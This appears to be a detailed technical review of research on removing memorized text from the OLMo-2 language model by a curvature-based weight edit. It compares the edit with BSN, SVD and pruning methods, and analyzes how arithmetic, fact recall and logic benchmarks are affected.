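High retention means little if the model was guessing before the edit. In three subtasks, the model has to track who holds which object through a series of swaps. With three, five and seven possible answers, guessing would score about 33%, 20% and 14%, and the unedited model scored 35%, 20% and 15%. On formal fallacies, where guessing would score 50%, it scored 54%. On a test of closing brackets in the right order, it scored zero both before and after the edit. These five subtasks can't show whether the edit spared logic, because the model could barely do them before the edit.

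The evidence that the edit preserves logical reasoning comes mainly from three other benchmarks: Boolean expressions, web of lies (working out who is telling the truth from a chain of statements) and logical deduction (putting objects in order from clues). The unedited model did much better than guessing on all three, and the edit caused no measurable loss. The test with an invented language also belongs to this group, but the researchers give no raw score for it.

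Correct guesses also make the damage to math look smaller. A model that guessed on every MMLU-Pro question would get at least 10% right. The model's math score fell from 13.4 points above 10% to 5.8 points above it, so the model retained about 44% of its margin over guessing. Navigation is a yes-or-no test, and the model's score fell from 20.8 points above 50% to 12.4, a retention of 60%. These corrected figures are closer to the 40% retained on multistep arithmetic, which has no answer options to guess from.

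### Whether the answer format explains the pattern

Answer format can't explain all of the loss in math. The model lost a third of its accuracy on MMLU-Pro math, where it only has to pick an option. A strict format also doesn't always lead to a loss. In word sorting, the model has to write out a whole list in the right order, and its score didn't change, though it was already low.

For facts, the answer format is harder to rule out as an explanation for the differences in scores. PopQA, TriviaQA and Relations all require the model to produce the answer itself. Relations tests facts such as countries' capitals, and the model retained 86% on it. OpenBookQA without the supporting fact and CommonsenseQA also depend on knowledge in the weights, but they offer a choice of answers, and the model retained 100% and 97% on them, respectively. Its scores in history and law also barely changed. Perhaps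 the edited model can still recognize facts that it can no longer produce. Or these tests may use more common knowledge than PopQA does, in which case the format is irrelevant. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by giving the edited model the PopQA questions with four options each.

TriviaQA-Open doesn't settle this, because the answer is usually somewhere in the article and the model can copy it.

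### BSN as a second kind of damage

The BSN scores show how a very different edit affects the same abilities. *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* (Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues, 2024) introduced BSN as one of five new methods and compared it with older ones.

The method trains a mask, which is a set of on-off switches, one for each weight. An on-off switch has no useful gradient, because a tiny change to its setting either does nothing or flips it completely. Training therefore uses a straight-through estimator, which keeps each switch fully on or off when making predictions but treats it as continuous when calculating how to adjust it. The trained mask identifies a small set of weights that the model needs to recite the chosen passages, and the method then sets those weights to zero.

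Subnet, an earlier version of BSN, often removed weights that the model also needed for other text. BSN adds a second term to the training objective, which penalizes the mask for including weights that matter for passages the model hasn't memorized. In Pythia 6.9B, a language model from the research group EleutherAI, Subnet cut recitation of the chosen passages from 89% to 3% but raised perplexity from 19.5 to 29.4. BSN cut recitation to 7% and raised perplexity only to 22.7.

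Merullo and colleagues trained their BSN mask on MLP weights in OLMo-2 7B, using the same 500 memorized passages they used to choose settings for the curvature edit. Their best setting had a sparsity ratio of 0.0015, which suggests the mask switched off about 1.5 weights in every thousand. The curvature edit, by contrast, rewrites every entry in six matrices.

BSN raised perplexity slightly more than the curvature edit did (to 23.59, against 22.84), but it changed the ranking of the most likely next tokens less. The researchers compared each edited model's top ten tokens with the original model's on ordinary text. On a scale where 1 means an identical ranking, BSN scored 0.97 and the curvature edit 0.91. BSN probably left most predictions almost unchanged and made a few much worse. If so, it may have done less damage than the curvature edit on a typical benchmark question, and matching the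 two edits on perplexity doesn't make them equally severe.

### What the comparison shows about general damage

BSN did little harm to most of the abilities that the curvature edit damaged. The model retained 90% of its score on GSM8K, 97% on PopQA, 98% on TriviaQA and 97% on MMLU-Pro math. Its score on multistep arithmetic fell by 2 points.

It did much more harm on other subtasks. Scores fell by 18.4 points on hyperbaton, in which the model picks the sentence with its adjectives in the natural order, and by 17.6 points on sports understanding, in which it judges whether a sentence about sport is plausible. In word sorting, the number of right answers fell from 34 to 1. These losses are between 4.5 and 6 standard errors. The curvature edit lowered the hyperbaton score by 4.4 points and the sports understanding score by 0.8 points, and did not lower the word sorting score.

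This is a double dissociation, and it counts against the simplest form of the general-damage explanation, which is that arithmetic and closed-book recall fail first under any kind of damage. Under BSN, adjective order failed well before arithmetic.

BSN spared logic as well as arithmetic. Scores on Boolean expressions, web of lies and logical deduction all stayed within a point of the originals, while BSN damaged a mix of language, knowledge and sorting tasks. The comparison with BSN therefore shows that arithmetic isn't always more fragile than abilities such as adjective ordering. It doesn't show that arithmetic and logic depend on different parts of the model, because no edit in the study harmed logic and spared arithmetic.

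Both edits also harmed some of the same abilities. Object counting fell 22.8 points under one edit and 16.8 under the other. GSM8K fell 6.5 points under BSN, much less than under the curvature edit. TriviaQA-Open fell slightly more under BSN than under the curvature edit, 5.2 points against 4.0, even though BSN barely affected the closed-book version. That difference is too small to be a notable result.

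Wrong answers from the BSN model are also hard to interpret. The mask's training rewards any output that isn't the memorized text, and the model often responds with nonsense, which Merullo and colleagues note also happens on some ordinary prompts. Given "The opposite of up is," the BSN model correctly continues with "down" and then repeats the word "measure." A test that needs only a short answer would mark this as correct, but one that needs several sentences of working could mark such output as a failure even if the model could still solve the problem. BIG-Bench Hard prompts include worked examples that have been on the web for years, so some of them may also trigger the nonsense directly. The lower scores on hyperbaton and sports understanding could therefore reflect garbled output rather than lost ability. Counting the unreadable wrong answers would settle this, but the researchers don't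 report that number.

On Relations, the third closed-book test, the table of raw scores gives 74.855 before editing, 64.390 after the curvature edit and 0.268 after BSN. The first two are clearly percentages, but the BSN score looks like a fraction, as in the rest of the table, which would make it 26.8%. Even then, BSN removed nearly two-thirds of the model's accuracy on Relations, but almost none on PopQA and TriviaQA. The figure may be an error, the Relations prompts may have triggered the nonsense, or BSN may badly damage some kinds of recall. Until someone checks, only two of the three tests support the claim that BSN spares closed-book recall.

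### Missing controls

The researchers published no benchmark scores for their SVD edit, which closely matched the curvature edit on recitation and perplexity. Comparing the two edits on benchmarks would be the most useful missing comparison, and it would take very little work because the researchers already have the SVD-edited model.

SVD ranks components by size alone, so it doesn't directly measure how often the model uses each one. The researchers suspect the edit works because the largest components tend to line up with the most common input patterns, but they don't test this directly.

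The researchers applied the SVD edit to all three MLP matrices in layer 21, with "pruning ratios" of 0.5% for the up and down matrices and 50% for the gate matrix. The paper doesn't make clear whether these shares were removed or kept. If they were kept, the up and down matrices had only about 20 of their 4,096 components left, and the edit nearly switched off the layer.

If arithmetic and closed-book recall also collapsed under the SVD edit, the curvature ranking would have little to do with why the model lost them. General damage or the location of the edit would be a better explanation, since layer 21 is close to the layers that the curvature edit changed. If both abilities survived, that would be much stronger evidence of a special link between them and low-curvature directions than the BSN results can provide, because the SVD edit is similar to the curvature edit and doesn't make the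 model produce nonsense.

A still simpler control would be to express the same six matrices in the same coordinates, zero randomly chosen entries until perplexity reached 22.8, and run the benchmarks again. Repeating this several times would show how much the pattern of drops in benchmark scores varies when the entries are chosen without using curvature.

Merullo and colleagues report benchmark scores only for their final settings. Scores for the milder edits they tried would show whether arithmetic starts to fail while general performance is still intact, or only once the damage is heavy. Scores for edits to other layers would test the location explanation.

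All of the benchmark results come from one model. The researchers also edited OLMo-2 1B, but they measured only recitation and perplexity for that model. Goodfire lists more capable models and mathematics harder than arithmetic among its open questions.

No replication of the benchmark results on another language model appears to have been published. The public reproduction, *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, lists expected figures but no results of its own, and its planned measurements cover only recitation and perplexity. It also wouldn't be an exact copy, because its instructions specify a first-generation OLMo model and layers 11 to 13. That range is scaled down from the one for the larger model, since the paper doesn't specify which layers the researchers edited in the 1B version.

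In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested a new way to suppress memorized text in four models with 360 million to 7 billion weights, but they didn't compare it with the curvature edit. Bernstein and colleagues followed up the curvature result, using exact curvature for each layer instead of K-FAC. They worked with small image classifiers and toy transformers, so they couldn't run benchmarks like GSM8K or TriviaQA, and they warn that the separation they found between layers may change in larger models.

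## Errors, fact frequency and internal activations in the edited model

A benchmark score doesn't distinguish errors in reasoning from errors in arithmetic. Merullo and colleagues therefore also read some of the model's written solutions, sorted its lost facts by type, and measured how strongly different tasks activate low-curvature directions. They offer the results as evidence that arithmetic and fact recall use some of the same parts of the model as reciting memorized text.

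### A correct plan with a wrong sum

In the paper's example from GSM8K, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has 4 times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The original model calculates 4 × 20 = 80 and 2 × 80 = 160, then adds 20 + 80 + 160 to get 260. The edited model writes the same solution word for word until the last sum, which it gives as 220.

Only the tens digit of the answer is wrong, so the answer is still roughly the right size. A forgotten carry doesn't explain the error, because it would have given 160. Either a damaged table of partial answers or a general method that had lost some precision could produce an error like this.

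Goodfire writes that this and similar examples suggest the drop in math performance comes largely from arithmetic errors. That may well be true, but neither the paper nor the explainer gives a count, and the researchers add that not every solution stayed so close to the original.

A useful count of the edited model's errors would leave out problems that the original model also got wrong. The original model failed 32.5% of GSM8K problems, and the edited one failed 55.3%. If the edit corrected none of the original errors, only 41% of the edited model's errors are new, and a random sample of them would consist mostly of old ones.

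*Quantization Meets Reasoning* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2025) also counts types of errors, but in models altered by quantization, which saves memory by storing weights with fewer bits. Five language models found and classified the first wrong step in each of 9,908 failed solutions, and human annotators settled the disagreements. Quantization mainly increased misapplied methods and calculation errors, while misunderstandings of the problem increased less. Quantization rounds weights throughout the model and doesn't single out low-curvature directions, so calculation errors within a sound plan may be a common result of damaging a language model.

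*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) reports error counts for models that write out long reasoning before they answer. In "overthinking" errors, a model reaches a correct answer and then abandons it. Under one severe form of quantization, these rose from 19 to 139 and made up 52% of all errors. The mix of errors can therefore vary with the model and the damage, so a count for the curvature edit could have differed from what the sheep example suggests.

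### A right answer from faulty reasoning

Merullo and colleagues present the opposite case, in which the edit corrects a mistake, with the Boolean problem "False or not (True) and False." Both versions of the model begin by correctly stating that "not" comes first, then "and," then "or." In that order, not True is False, False and False is False, and False or False is False.

The original model splits the expression into two parts, "False or not (True)" and "False." It joins them with "or" and answers True. The edited model makes the same split but joins the parts with "and," as the problem does, and correctly answers False.

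The edited model's reasoning still contains two mistakes. It splits the expression so that "or" is evaluated before "and," which breaks the rule it has just stated. Both versions of the model also evaluate the first part as True, when it is False. Neither mistake affects the edited model's answer, because anything joined to False by "and" is False. The edit repaired one step, but this is a poor example of improved logic. On a test with two possible answers, bad reasoning can still produce the correct one.

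### How much each calculation suffers

Suppose that a word problem needs $n$ calculations, each with retention $r$, and that the edit affects them independently. The whole problem then has retention $r^n$. GSM8K retained 66%, so

$$r = 0.66^{1/n}.$$

The table gives the result for several values of $n$. The last column reverses the calculation, starting from the 74% retention inferred for the bare two-digit sums.

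| Calculations per problem | Retention per calculation that gives 66% overall | Overall retention if each calculation retains 74% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 55% |
| 3 | 87% | 41% |
| 4 | 90% | 30% |
| 8 | 95% | 9% |

With four calculations per problem, the edit would need to break only about one in ten calculations to cause the entire drop in GSM8K accuracy. If faulty reasoning caused some of the drop, the edit broke even fewer calculations. Yet it broke about a quarter of the standalone arithmetic problems that the model previously got right.

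Part of the reason may be that the sheep problem uses easier numbers. It multiplies round numbers by 4 and by 2, whereas 45% of the additions in the bare sums require carrying if those sums use random two-digit numbers. Easy calculations probably also appear more often in training text.

The surrounding text may also help by providing clues that a bare sum lacks. By the time the model adds up the sheep, it has already worked out that Toulouse alone has 160, which rules out many wrong totals.

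A third possibility is that the edit damages some calculations much more than others. If a third of the problems each contained one calculation that the model could no longer do, and all other calculations were unaffected, the model would still retain about 66% of its GSM8K accuracy. We would expect such uneven damage if the model looks up arithmetic answers, whereas a general method that had become less reliable would fail occasionally on many different sums.

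Researchers could separate these possibilities by posing the calculations from GSM8K solutions as bare sums, and by putting the bare sums into word problems. If the model got the same sums wrong in both settings, the numbers would matter more than the context.

It would also help to record the probability the model assigns to the right answer, even when another answer ranks first. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) did this for models with a layer removed, comparing the probability of the correct first token before and after the removal on 200 short problems such as (7 + 5) − 6. In the edited OLMo-2, this measurement would show whether 85, the right answer to 47 + 38, ranked just below 84 or much lower. A narrow miss would suggest that the edit had removed a fine adjustment, while a much lower rank would fit a missing entry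 or a broken procedure.

### Which facts the model lost

Merullo and colleagues compared the 26 types of fact in Relations and report that accuracy on the most frequent types, including largest cities and the lead singers of bands, changed by a few points or not at all. Accuracy fell most on the least frequent types. On company CEOs, it fell 78% relative to its starting level, so the edited model named 22 CEOs correctly for every 100 that the original model did.

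The researchers didn't count how often these facts appear in OLMo-2's training text. They took the frequency order from earlier work that Merullo also led, on a first-generation OLMo model with different training data, and assumed the two models were similar enough for the order to apply to both.

Even that order isn't based directly on frequency. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) asked whether one linear function could turn the model's internal vector for any musician into its vector for that musician's instrument. They tested such functions by running them backward to calculate changes to the musician's vector, such as one that should make the model answer "guitar" instead of "trumpet" for Miles Davis. The success rate of these changes had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the subject and the answer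 appeared together in the training text.

That link is strong, but it has exceptions. The model could name a star's constellation 84% of the time, although the linear function worked only 44% of the time and each star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average. Merullo, Smith and colleagues warn that they can't draw causal conclusions about frequency, because that would require training new models on altered data.

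The scores for the frequent relations are based on very few questions. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023), which introduced the dataset, lists 24 questions about largest cities and 21 about lead singers. One answer changes these scores by more than four points, so a change of "a few points" is about one answer, and a real loss of ten points could easily go unnoticed. The dataset has 298 questions about CEOs, which is enough to rule out chance as the reason for a 78% drop.

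CEOs and largest cities also differ in ways other than frequency. Almost every company has a different CEO, and companies change CEOs over time, so the training text may link several names to one company. Even without this edit, GPT-J, an older model, answered only about 30% of the CEO questions but nearly all of those about largest cities.

### Why frequency fits several explanations

If better counts confirmed the pattern, the lookup reading could explain it. The name of an obscure company's CEO would have its own rarely used entry in the weights, which the edit would remove while keeping the entries for well-known facts.

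The rare-use explanation predicts the same pattern without assuming that facts are stored as separate entries. The model might use a shared mechanism to connect companies with their CEOs. If it seldom uses this mechanism on ordinary text, the edit would remove it and impair recall across the whole category, even if the names remained stored elsewhere.

General damage could also produce this pattern, because models are usually less sure of rare facts. For example, if an edit randomly shifts the log-odds between the right answer and the most likely wrong answer, with a standard deviation of 2, it will overturn a lead of 4 about 2% of the time and a lead of 1 about 31% of the time. Random shifts could not overturn more than half of the right answers if each had only one alternative, but a question about a CEO has many possible wrong names, so a 78% loss is still possible.

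Comparing facts within one category would be more revealing. If the 22% of CEO answers that survived the edit were mostly about famous companies, the edit probably either removed facts one by one or changed the answers that the model gave with the least confidence. If answers about famous and obscure companies failed equally often, the edit would more likely have damaged mechanisms that many facts share. Researchers could then compare facts to which the original model assigned equal probability but that differ in frequency. General damage should affect those facts equally, while removing facts one by one should affect the rarer ones more.

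The counting is practical because OLMo-2's training text is public. Merullo, Smith and colleagues built a tool that searched about two trillion tokens for 10,000 terms in roughly a day on 900 processors.

### How strongly each task activates the flat directions

The activation measurements concern the vector of activations, $a$, that goes into a matrix. Merullo and colleagues split this vector into the input patterns that K-FAC had found, which they sorted from high to low curvature and grouped into bands, such as the top 10% and the bottom 50%. If $P_B a$ is the part of the vector in band $B$, the activation ratio between memorized text and a task is

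$$R_B=\frac{\lVert P_B\,a_{\text{memorized}}\rVert}{\lVert P_B\,a_{\text{task}}\rVert}.$$

Suppose a task produces a vector with length 5 in the top band and 1 in the bottom band, and memorized text produces lengths of 4 and 1.6. Dividing the memorized-text length by the task length gives ratios of 0.8 in the top band and 1.6 in the bottom band. The gap between the ratios matters more than their size, because a memorized passage that produced larger vectors overall would raise both ratios by the same factor.

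In layer 22, just before the edited layers, memorized passages activated the bottom half of patterns 23.1% more strongly than ordinary text did. Ordinary text activated the top 10% of patterns 26% more strongly than memorized passages did.

The researchers compared tasks in layers 23 to 25, the ones they edited. Memorized text activated the bottom half about 1.6 times as strongly as OpenBookQA prompts that included the relevant fact. Boolean expressions also looked more like ordinary text than like memorized text. Two-digit sums and TriviaQA resembled memorized text, in that their activation relative to ordinary text was higher in the bottom half than in the top 10%. Since these two tasks lost accuracy and the other two didn't, the researchers conclude that the ratios predict how brittle a task is.

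These ratios are good evidence that the edit disturbed some tasks more than others. It removes components that respond to weak or unusual input patterns, so it changes a layer's output more when the input contains many such patterns. The edit probably disturbed arithmetic and trivia more than open-book questions, which makes it less likely that arithmetic and trivia failed only because their tests allow no error. But either stored answers or rarely used procedures could produce these ratios.

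### Limits of the ratios

The figure covers four tasks, though its caption mentions only three. The edit harmed two of them and spared the other two. If the ratios were unrelated to the damage, they would still rank both harmed tasks above both spared ones one time in six. The researchers ran the edited model on dozens of other tests and subtests, so they could check the prediction much more thoroughly. TriviaQA with and without the article would be an especially useful pair, since the questions are nearly the same and the losses are very different.

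The ratios also leave out half of the curvature score, because the researchers project activations onto input patterns alone and use no gradients. In a gate or up matrix, each input pattern is paired with 11,008 output patterns, and the edit can keep some of those pairs and remove others. For any given output pattern, the score rises with the strength of the input pattern, so sorting the inputs by score also sorts them by how strongly they occur in the sampled text.

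A high reading in the bottom half may therefore mean only that a task's activations are unusual. A prompt with five solved sums followed by a sixth doesn't look much like ordinary prose. Boolean expressions are also unusual text, but the BIG-Bench Hard prompts surround them with English explanations, which may make their activations more typical.

Bernstein and colleagues used a measure that does include gradients. For each training image, they calculated how much it contributed to the curvature along each direction in the first layer of a small image classifier. When the network had to memorize images of random noise, those images contributed mainly to the low-curvature directions, while real photographs dominated the high-curvature ones. In a second experiment, the network had to memorize wrong labels for ordinary photographs, and mislabeled and correctly labeled photographs contributed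 in the same proportion across the whole range of curvature. The network memorized material in both experiments, but the measure distinguished the memorized images only when the images themselves were unusual.

Merullo and colleagues got a different result with their own image models, which they also trained on ordinary pictures with some wrong labels. In the last layer, correctly labeled pictures activated the top 10% of patterns more than twice as strongly as mislabeled ones. Memorization can therefore affect activations even when the input is ordinary, perhaps because later layers already represent a memorized picture differently. The edited layers in OLMo-2 are also fairly late, so this result is the more relevant of the two and supports the researchers' interpretation.

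Even a perfect measure of a direction's activity would not show that a task depends on it. A direction can respond strongly to a sum without affecting the answer, and a weak response can determine whether the model answers 84 or 85. In one example of this mismatch, the mislabeled photographs contributed to the first layer's curvature in the same way as the correctly labeled ones, yet the network's accuracy on the two groups diverged when Bernstein and colleagues kept only that layer's high-curvature directions.

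To test whether arithmetic depends more on the removed components than open-book questions do, an experiment would have to control for how much the edit changes activations. Researchers could measure the change in the output of layers 23 to 25 on each task, then weaken the edit for arithmetic until the two changes matched. If arithmetic still lost more accuracy, it would have to be more sensitive to the loss of those components. If the difference disappeared, arithmetic would have lost more accuracy under the original edit only because its activations changed more.

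## Controlled experiments on what low curvature measures

Nobody knows which sums OLMo-2 has memorized, so when it gets a sum wrong after the edit, we can't tell what the edit removed. Image classifiers allow better control. If researchers randomly assign the label "teapot" to a photograph of a dog, a network can learn that label only by memorizing it.

### Random labels in an image model

Merullo and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of the training pictures in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and trained a vision transformer with 86 million weights on the result. They collected curvature statistics from 10,000 training pictures. They edited the MLP matrices in the first and last of the network's 12 layers, keeping 75% of the curvature mass, and for comparison edited the same layers with SVD.

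| | Random labels reproduced | True labels given for the same pictures | Accuracy on new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 81.6% | 10.5% | 67.0% |
| Curvature edit | 3.5% | 66.5% | 71.7% |
| SVD edit | 3.5% | 58.9% | 67.8% |

After the curvature edit, the network classified the mislabeled pictures almost as well as pictures it had never seen. It must have been able to recognize them all along, with the memorized label overriding the right answer. Accuracy on new pictures also rose. The same network trained without random labels reaches 77.2%, so the edit won back a little under half of what the random labels had cost. (Elsewhere the paper gives 68.7% for the unedited network, which would make it about a third.)

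Random labels follow no rule, so this result shows that low-curvature directions can hold purely memorized content, but not that they hold nothing else. Most ImageNet categories have similar numbers of pictures, so the network had no obviously rare skill to lose, and an average over 1,000 categories would hide a loss in a few of them.

The separation also depends on weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights during training. Merullo and colleagues trained versions of the network with different amounts of it. More weight decay usually made memorized and ordinary pictures differ more in which directions they activated, with a large jump at a setting of about 0.3.

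### Noise images and flipped labels

Bernstein and colleagues worked with ResNet-20, a small image classifier, and CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They computed curvature exactly, so K-FAC's errors can't affect their results. They kept only the $k$ directions with the highest curvature in a layer and measured what the network could still do.

One experiment added 500 images of random noise with random labels to the training data and trained the network until it got every training image right. With only the top 45 directions of the first layer kept, the network classified photographs about as well as before, including ones not used in training, but got fewer than 30% of the noise images right, compared with 10% for guessing. The first layer of a standard ResNet-20 has 432 weights, so about a tenth of its directions were enough for the photographs.

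In the last layer, accuracy on photographs and noise images rose together as $k$ increased, so no choice of $k$ separated them. But Merullo and colleagues got their best results by editing the first and last layers. The best place to edit evidently varies between networks, so these experiments can't show whether editing other layers of OLMo-2 would have removed different abilities.

In another experiment, Bernstein and colleagues gave 10% of the photographs wrong labels. They computed the curvature once from only correctly labeled photographs and once from a sample that included mislabeled ones. In a late layer, the curvature from correctly labeled photographs separated the two groups well. With only the top directions kept, the network preserved its accuracy on ordinary photographs but reproduced fewer of the wrong labels, often giving the true label instead. The separation was weaker when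 the sample included mislabeled photographs, and it broke down when the researchers ranked directions across all layers at once.

Because the Fisher matrix doesn't use the labels, the two calculations differed only in which photographs they included. Mislabeled photographs made up about a tenth of the full training set, enough to push the directions that stored their labels up the ranking. Leaving a skill out of the sample should push the directions that skill uses down. Curvature therefore depends on the sample as well as the weights, and low curvature means that a direction matters little for the particular text or images in that sample.

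Bernstein and colleagues also removed directions that mattered for one image at a time. With ten classes, a single image can have at most nine directions of nonzero curvature. Removing all nine for a noise image left accuracy on the training photographs at 100% but lowered accuracy on the noise images as a group to 75.6%. The network had memorized 500 unrelated labels but stored them partly in shared directions. Memorized items can therefore fail together, so if many sums fail together in OLMo-2, they did not necessarily depend on a common rule.

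### A network that memorizes tasks

Bernstein and colleagues ran an experiment that resembles arithmetic more closely than experiments on pictures do. They trained small transformers with three blocks, each containing attention and an MLP, on sequences of solved problems. Each problem gave five numbers and an answer, computed by multiplying each number by its own hidden factor and adding the results. The factors stayed the same throughout a sequence, so the model could infer them from the earlier problems and use them to answer the last one (in-context learning).

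All the training sequences came from a limited set of hidden factors. Early in training, the model got better at sequences with factors that weren't in the training set. Later it memorized the training factors and got worse at new ones, moving from a general method toward something like a lookup table of the tasks it was trained on.

Keeping only the high-curvature directions of the second block's MLP made the model worse on the tasks it had memorized and better on new ones, where it recovered about half of the performance it had lost since its best point in training. The same edit to any other layer, including the second block's attention and the other two MLPs, made the model worse on both.

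The edit removed a lookup mechanism from this small transformer, which then used a general method that still worked, but the edit made OLMo-2 worse at arithmetic. If OLMo-2 used stored answers for arithmetic, either it had no good general method to fall back on or the edit damaged that method too. The experiment on the small transformer can't distinguish these possibilities, because the same general method applied to every training sequence and so was never rare.

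### When useful features look like noise

The linear model in which Bernstein and colleagues found weak useful features blending into memorized noise is simple enough to solve with algebra.

Each example has $r$ useful features and $d$ "barcode" features. Useful feature $j$ is either $+\mu_j$ or $-\mu_j$, and its sign determines one part of the correct label. The barcode features are random numbers with variance 1 that are unrelated to the label but make each example recognizable. Some training labels have the wrong sign. When the model fits $n$ examples, it uses the barcodes to match these wrong labels, which is a form of memorization.

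If we knew which features were barcodes, we could delete them after training. This would lower the expected squared error on new examples by

$$\Delta R = V\,\frac{d}{n-r-d-1},$$

where $V$ is the variance that the wrong signs add to the labels. With 10 useful features, 125 barcode features and 510 examples, the fraction is 125/374, so deleting the barcodes lowers the error by a third of $V$.

The curvature edit doesn't know which features are barcodes. In a linear model, the curvature along a direction is the variance of the inputs in that direction, so the edit can only keep the directions with the most variance. Every barcode feature has a true variance of 1, but in a finite sample some combinations of them vary more by chance. In the example, the largest reaches about 2.25. A useful feature stands out from these combinations only if its true variance satisfies

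$$\mu_j^2 > 1+\sqrt{\frac{d}{n-r}},$$

which is 1.5 here. Below this threshold, the directions computed from the sample mix the useful feature with barcodes, and an edit that discards the low-variance directions discards much of the feature too. More data lowers the threshold, but never below 1, so no amount of data separates out a useful feature that varies less than a barcode.

This makes the coarse-edit reading precise. The threshold doesn't depend on the size of the label that feature $j$ determines, so the edit will treat a weak feature as noise even if that feature is the only source of a large and perfectly regular part of the answer.

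The model has no rare features. If it had one with a squared size of 10 that was present in one example in 20 and zero otherwise, that feature would have a variance of 0.5. This is well below the threshold, even though the feature would be ten times as strong as a barcode whenever it appeared.

How many directions to discard depends on how many labels are wrong. The model predicts best with every direction kept when few labels are wrong, but with an intermediate number when many are, because removing some directions that memorize individual examples is then worth losing some weak features. The image transformer, trained with a tenth of its labels randomized, did better on new images after the edit. OLMo-2 got worse at predicting ordinary text, so by this standard its edit did more harm than good.

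None of these models had to learn a skill that was both rare and general, and the argument about arithmetic depends on that case. A direct test would train a network on ordinary photographs, a few hundred noise images, and equally few images that follow their own simple rule. If the edit removed the network's ability to apply the rule as thoroughly as its memory of the noise images, low curvature would indicate rarity rather than memorization. Bernstein and colleagues also point out that they ignore interactions between layers, and that memorized content with meaning and structure may behave differently from noise.

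Model size could matter as well. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026), a study of rare-task retention that Goodfire took part in, argues that a larger model can learn parts of the data that a smaller one would miss even with unlimited training text. The largest language model that Merullo and colleagues edited has seven billion weights. If the argument is right, rare skills may be less secure in that model than in a bigger one.

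### How much mathematics the OLMo-2 sample contained

The rare-use explanation works only if arithmetic was rare in the text used to compute the curvature statistics. Merullo and colleagues describe this text as about 20 million tokens from "Dolmino/OLMo mixtures," but don't give the proportions. These are the two sets of text the Allen Institute trained the model on, and they differ greatly in how much mathematics they contain.

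The main training set has 3.9 trillion tokens, of which more than 95% are web pages. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, the set's two mathematical sources hold about 24 billion tokens, or 0.6%, though the web pages also contain some mathematics. The institute used a smaller set, Dolmino, in a final stage called mid-training. Mathematics makes up 20.8% of the 50-billion-token version used for the 7B model.

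The table shows this effect for a direction that the model uses only in mathematical text. The last two columns give the direction's average curvature relative to its value on a sample drawn from the main set alone, assuming the model uses the direction equally often in all mathematical text.

| Sample | Mathematics | Mathematical tokens in 20 million | Relative curvature, true average | Relative curvature, K-FAC |
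|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main set only | 0.6% | 0.12 million | 1 | 1 |
| Half of each | 10.7% | 2.1 million | 17 | 300 |
| Dolmino only | 20.8% | 4.2 million | 34 | 1,100 |

If even a moderate share of the sample came from Dolmino, mathematics was not rare in it. Most of Dolmino's mathematics consists of grade-school word problems rewritten as conversations or worked solutions. GSM8K contains the same kind of problem, and the edited model lost a third of its accuracy there. Boolean expressions and chains of truth-tellers and liars are surely much less common in either set, yet the model kept its scores on them. The rarity of a topic therefore can't explain which scores fell.

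The rare-use explanation can still hold if it is about how often the model uses a mechanism rather than how often a topic appears. Logic puzzles may depend on mechanisms that the model uses for many kinds of text, while calculation may need its own. Even in a worked solution, most tokens are words or copied numbers. If the model has to calculate one in 20 mathematical tokens, calculated tokens make up about 1% of a pure Dolmino sample. K-FAC would then still score a direction used only for calculation about 100 times too low.

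Bare arithmetic problems were rare in any case. Dolmino includes 11 million tokens of exercises such as "77 * 14 = 1078," so a sample of 20 million tokens would contain about 4,400 tokens of them. The institute added the exercises because the model kept making mistakes in individual steps of its solutions, and reports that they helped dramatically. That could mean the model memorized many products and sums, or that practice improved a general method.

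Mid-training raised the model's GSM8K score from 24.1% to 67.5%, and the edit lowered it to 44.7%. The edit didn't simply undo mid-training, because it also lowered the TriviaQA score from 78.0% to 64.8%, far below the 74.6% the model scored before mid-training.

The test described earlier, which collects the statistics from text full of arithmetic, would take one more pass over about 20 million tokens but no new training.

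### How reference text affects pruning and knowledge editing

Other researchers have varied the sample in related methods, such as pruning, which sets many of a model's weights to zero to make it smaller. Pruning methods often run the model on a short calibration text to estimate which weights matter.

In *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026) removed 60% of the weights in Llama 3.1 8B with SparseGPT, which uses calibration text to estimate each layer's curvature and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for those it removes. Each calibration text had 128 passages of 2,048 tokens. The table gives retention, averaged over eight runs. "General" covers TriviaQA and guessing the last word of a passage.

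| Calibration text | General | Common sense | Code | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages (C4) | 60.7% | 84.4% | 0.4% | 14.5% |
| Math problems (MetaMath) | 46.2% | 81.8% | 19.9% | 52.2% |
| Mixture weighted toward code | 58.1% | 84.0% | 59.8% | 21.8% |
| Equal mixture of four kinds | 59.7% | 85.3% | 52.3% | 37.8% |

Changing about 260,000 tokens of calibration text more than tripled how much of its mathematical performance the model kept, but lowered its general score by a quarter. Much of the damage to code and mathematics came from the choice of text, though a researcher who had tried only web pages might have concluded that these abilities depend on especially fragile mechanisms.

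Even after calibration on math problems, the model kept only about half of its math performance but more than 80% of its common-sense performance. The common-sense questions are multiple-choice, so guessing raises that score. Wanda, a method that uses only the size of weights and activations, was much less sensitive to the calibration text than the curvature method. With Wanda, the model kept 12.4% of its math performance after calibration on web pages and 17.9% after calibration on math problems.

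Two other studies agree on the direction of the effect but not on its size. *What We Keep of What We Forget* (2026) covers models whose MLP layers are divided into many "experts," with each token using only a few. Three models kept essentially all of their GSM8K accuracy after a quarter of their experts were removed, with GSM8K training problems as the calibration text. *Think Before You Prune* (2025) covers models trained to reason at length. Calibrating on math reasoning instead of general training text improved accuracy on hard mathematics by 7.1–8.4%, but even with the general text, the pruned model's GSM8K score fell by only 3.3%. Mild pruning of a strong model can evidently leave simple arithmetic mostly intact even when the calibration text contains little of it.

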